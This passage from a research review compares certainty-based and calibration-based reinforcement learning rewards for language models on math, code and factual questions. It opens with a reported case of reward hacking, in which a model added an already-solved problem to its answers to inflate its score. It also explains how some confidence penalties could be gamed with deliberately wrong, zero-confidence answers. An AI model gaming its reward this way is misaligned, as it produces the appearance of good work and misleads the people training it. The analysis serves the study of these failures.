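Xuandong Zhao and colleagues saw one such failure when a fixed copy of the original model computed the scores. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training. However, the main runs lasted only 58 updates for the two smallest models and 117 for the larger ones.

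Over that period, they found no sign that certainty had stopped tracking correctness. Certainty rose overall, but it separated right from wrong solutions on MATH500 better after training with self-certainty than after training with reference answers.

### Code reasoning

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the first study, found the opposite on programming problems. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 problems, sampling 16 solutions to each. They compared four certainty rewards with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded programs for passing tests. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

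| Reward | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (around step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Low entropy of the predictions | 16.6% (around step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Average log-probability of the tokens written | 15.1% (around step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Gap between the two most likely tokens | 15.0% (around step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100 and showed no such decline. Early in training, the certainty rewards did about as well as the tests.

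Jin and colleagues report that by step 100, the average response under the certainty rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Words associated with reasoning also became much rarer. Under GRPO, the average response was about 5,300 tokens. According to the appendix, however, responses under three of the four rewards eventually grew to nearly the limit of 8,192 tokens. In both accounts, the model's predictions became almost certain, but its programs didn't improve.

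Jin and colleagues then sampled eight solutions per problem from the models at step 105 and compared the certainty of right and wrong ones. Training on certainty had raised the scores of both groups. The scores also overlapped more than they did after GRPO, and this overlap made certainty less useful for finding errors. Because the comparison is with the GRPO-trained model rather than the starting model, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from certainty training worsening the separation and how much from GRPO improving it.

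This result needn't contradict the earlier one on mathematics. The subject and models were different, and the code runs had no drift penalty. Adding a penalty slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether certainty training before GRPO could reduce the number of tests needed. They took models from several points in the self-certainty run and trained each for 40 more steps with real tests. Starting from step 50 gave 15.1%, practically the same as GRPO from the beginning. Starting from steps 80 and 105 gave 12.5% and 12.0%. For the other three rewards, the best results from steps 50 and 105 differed by less than half a point, so the lasting damage was clear mainly for self-certainty.

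Certainty rewards compared less well with random rewards than in the first study. When trained with a longer response limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% with random rewards, 14.5% with the best certainty reward and 18.5% with real tests. Qwen3-4B, however, scored 41.5% on the same test with self-certainty and 34.6% with GRPO, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can avoid the collapse. Size alone can't explain it, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model did collapse. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-4B scored about the same with self-certainty (26.3%) as with GRPO (26.5%).

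They advise obtaining real tests where possible and otherwise using certainty rewards only early in training, with a moderate number of solutions per problem and a high sampling temperature, which makes the solutions more varied. The high temperature helps only if training stops in time. With self-certainty as the reward, the highest temperature they tried gave a slightly higher peak accuracy, 15.8%, but accuracy then fell to 11.0%, below the 12.8% at the end of the lowest-temperature run.

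### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach keeps the reference answers and asks the model to state its confidence, then rewards it for being accurate about its own chances. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one costs *q*². If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

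$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence *q* equals *p*, the chance of being right. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that reports 60% gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that reports 100% gets 0.20. The usual reward would average 0.60 in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to report uncertainty. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

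Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty can create the same incentive even when right answers earn a point. If a model has probability *p* of being right and reports that as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below about 65%. The model would then score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong with 0% confidence, which earns a reward of zero.

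Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The separate classifier in the table is a second model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
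|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the usual reward must have reported close to 100% confidence on almost every HotpotQA question, because its calibration error equals its error rate. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also made stated confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On HotpotQA, however, the average token probability of the usual model's answers ranked them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's errors that its stated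 confidence left out.

HotpotQA was also a favourable test because Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was visibly missing. The other tests lacked this cue. The model's calibration error on them was 0.21, about half that of the base model but still large. On some of these tests, the model also gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right.

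The reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. Adding that request after ordinary training reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip analyzing its uncertainty. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

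In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on factual questions with a mathematically identical reward. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8% and calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, although another 31% of wrong answers still had confidence between 50% and 70%. Confidence in right answers also fell, but by less. Before training, average confidence was about 9 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Afterwards it was 16 to 36 points higher, depending on the test. Rewarding honest reports widened this gap, whereas rewarding certainty in the code experiments had narrowed it.

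### Marking doubtful reasoning

A confidence score at the end of an answer can't show which step was doubtful. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write an "uncertain" marker in its reasoning whenever it doubted a fact. The reward depended on the answer and on whether the response contained a marker:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
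| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

A response with more than two markers receives an extra penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, it scores 7*p* − 2 on average when unmarked and 3.5*p* when marked, so marking scores higher whenever *p* is below 57%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would mark many right answers, since half of the answers to which it assigns a 50% chance of being right are right.

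Guo and colleagues used a simple rule to separate errors of knowledge, in which the model relies on a false fact, from other errors. Unmarked errors of knowledge fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers, while marked ones rose from 35.0% to 80.1%. The other errors made up the remaining 16% or so. On 1,100 held-out questions, 27% of all wrong answers still had no marker. In one of them, the model had to name the sport with positions called driver, bucket, hole and point. It answered "golf" instead of water polo in a single step, with no reasoning in which doubt could have appeared.

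The model also marked 41% of its correct answers as uncertain, which is 19.2% of all the held-out questions. For example, it correctly gave 1966 as the year England won the World Cup, but then expressed doubt. Treated as a two-level confidence score, the marker has an AUROC of about 0.66 on these questions. A second published evaluation of the same design gives about 0.70.

Before training, the model given the same instruction marked 39% of its wrong answers and about 8% of its right ones, which also gives an AUROC of 0.66. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the model marking answers more readily, as the reward encourages, rather than getting better at telling which ones are wrong. But the comparison may overstate how well the untrained model could identify its errors, because it often failed to give a final answer at all, and such failures are easier to flag than plausible mistakes.

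The training questions were similar to those in TriviaQA. The next table shows the trained model's results on TriviaQA and four other tests, with shares calculated from the published results.

| Test | Accuracy | Right answers marked | Wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 23% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 40.8% | 42% | 67% |
| HotpotQA | 27.8% | 42% | 82% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.6% | 17% | 74% |
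| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 85% | 95% |

The model marked most of its wrong answers on every test, so the marking carried over to other sets of questions. How well the marker separated right from wrong answers varied much more. It worked best on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. On MuSiQue, which also requires combining facts, the model marked 95% of its answers, so checking the marked ones would have meant checking nearly all of them.

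The same training worked with Qwen2.5-7B, which marked 73% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones on the held-out questions. All of these tests ask for short facts. Guo and colleagues expect that programming and long agent tasks may need several kinds of marker, because models can fail at them in more ways.
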